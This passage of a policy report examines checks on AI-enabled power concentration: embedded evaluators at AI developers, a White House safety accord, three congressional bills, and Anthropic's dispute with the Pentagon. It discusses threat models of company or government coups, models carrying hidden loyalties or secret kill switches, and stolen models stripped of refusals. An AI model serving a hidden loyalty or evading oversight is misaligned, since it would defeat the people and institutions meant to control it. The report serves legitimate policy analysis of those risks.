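Local governments can be captured, however. The patrons who delivered blocs of votes in India were local, and a town that depends on one factory may elect whomever the factory's owner supports. National or state governments can also take away a town's money and powers. Towns don't own the chips or the models either, so they can choose among AI suppliers but have little control over them.

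### Evaluators and auditors inside the companies

Two developers have voluntarily given outsiders inside access. In October 2026, one of them, Anthropic, gave six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators*, the company compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto the six evaluators' reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

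OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These evaluators could discover a hidden model or a suspicious change in training, and a public report might lead a legislature or customers to act, but the evaluators cannot stop a release themselves. Bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, whereas METR has access because the companies agreed to it. A company planning something illegitimate could narrow or end that access, which would itself be a warning sign, provided the evaluators could disclose it publicly.

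September's voluntary White House commitment covers more companies. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its official name, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Amazon and Microsoft, which own much of the world's AI computing power, are not among the six.

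Each company that signed the accord promised to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess them, and create a board committee to study the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the signatories left open the possibility of turning these steps into law later. Under these steps, each company pays an auditor and answers to its own board. None of the steps gives a company the right to inspect a rival, although Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

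The commitment had no dates until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have now agreed to form safety monitoring teams, hire auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by then. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

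Companies made similar promises to the White House in 2023 and kept them unevenly. They did especially badly at showing that they protected their models from theft, which matters here because a thief could remove a stolen model's refusals. In a joint letter in September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked the Senate to go further, with binding government safety standards and compulsory independent audits. The White House commitment may still be useful preparation, since a later law would work sooner if companies already had auditors and internal controls.

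### Three bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, each of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
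| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Models must meet government safety standards |

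None of these is law. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with sponsors from both parties, is still a discussion draft. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to stop a company from pulling far ahead in secret, because evaluators would test models before the company used them internally as well as before release. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of research. Hashim and colleagues point out that the Act could in effect ban fully automated AI research. This would act earlier than Cotra's sales rule, by preventing the sudden acceleration that makes a small lead valuable.

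The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would not start for 18 months. If research went ten times as fast during that time, developers would make as much progress as in 15 years at the old pace before the main rules applied.

Large companies may also shape the law to suit themselves. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the bill much weaker than the version of the FRONTIER Act then under discussion. He argues that the bill might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Legislators need advice from companies because they know most about their own models. Legislators could judge that advice more easily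 if they had expert staff and capable AI of their own.

A strong regulator could also be misused. The Commerce Secretary answers to the president, who could reward friendly companies or punish critics through the power to block models. Hadshar warns that government oversight of AI companies could make a coup by a company less likely and an abuse of power by officials more likely. Audits for hidden loyalties involve a similar trade-off, because they would catch both a company that planned to seize power and one that had secretly kept a way to switch off its systems if a government misused them.

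The size of this trade-off depends on which actors are most dangerous. Torges attributes about 8 percentage points of his 23 per cent estimate to company leaders, which leaves about 15 for the other routes, most of which involve a head of government. If a new regulator halved the risk from company leaders, removing 4 points, the total would still rise if the regulator also increased the risk from the other routes by more than 27 per cent, or about 4 points. These are rough personal estimates, but they suggest that a law aimed at companies should also limit what the president can do with the new powers.

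Forethought wants representatives of all major parties to see what developers' models can do and who is using them, so that officials could not easily hide a dangerous arrangement with a company. State governments are another possible check. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three federal bills would leave stronger state laws in force, so a president who told the federal regulator to ignore a favoured company could not cancel that company's duties under those laws.

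### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can also try to limit the government through contracts. Forethought considers this especially promising because it is fairly easy to arrange and could give each side a veto over dangerous uses. Stead and Hobbs call the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the company insisted on such limits, a "warning shot" for how AI could concentrate power.

Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes the resulting court decisions in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a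 federal appeals court upheld the other by two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government's argument has some force. An army that depends on a model its supplier can alter is exposed to the hidden loyalties that Forethought fears. Voters can also remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. But the restrictions Anthropic wanted were public, so officials knew about them and could choose another supplier. The restrictions also covered work that many people once did and could refuse to do.

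A supplier can restrict how a customer uses a model without being able to change the model secretly. The military could run a fixed copy on its own computers and check its fingerprint regularly, which would greatly reduce Anthropic's ability to interfere after delivery. Inspectors would still have to look for anything hidden in the model during its original training. The contract could forbid mass surveillance, and a court could enforce that term without giving Anthropic any control over the military's systems.

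Even if courts protect companies that refuse, the government can look for one that agrees. If five companies could supply a surveillance system and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of refusing, there would be a 67 per cent chance that at least one agreed. Forethought recommends buying military AI from several suppliers so that no single disloyal company could control the army, but this makes any one company's refusal less effective. A law against mass surveillance would bind all five companies, and a president could not repeal it without Congress. Enforcing it against the president would still require officials, or AI systems trained to follow the law, to obey the courts.
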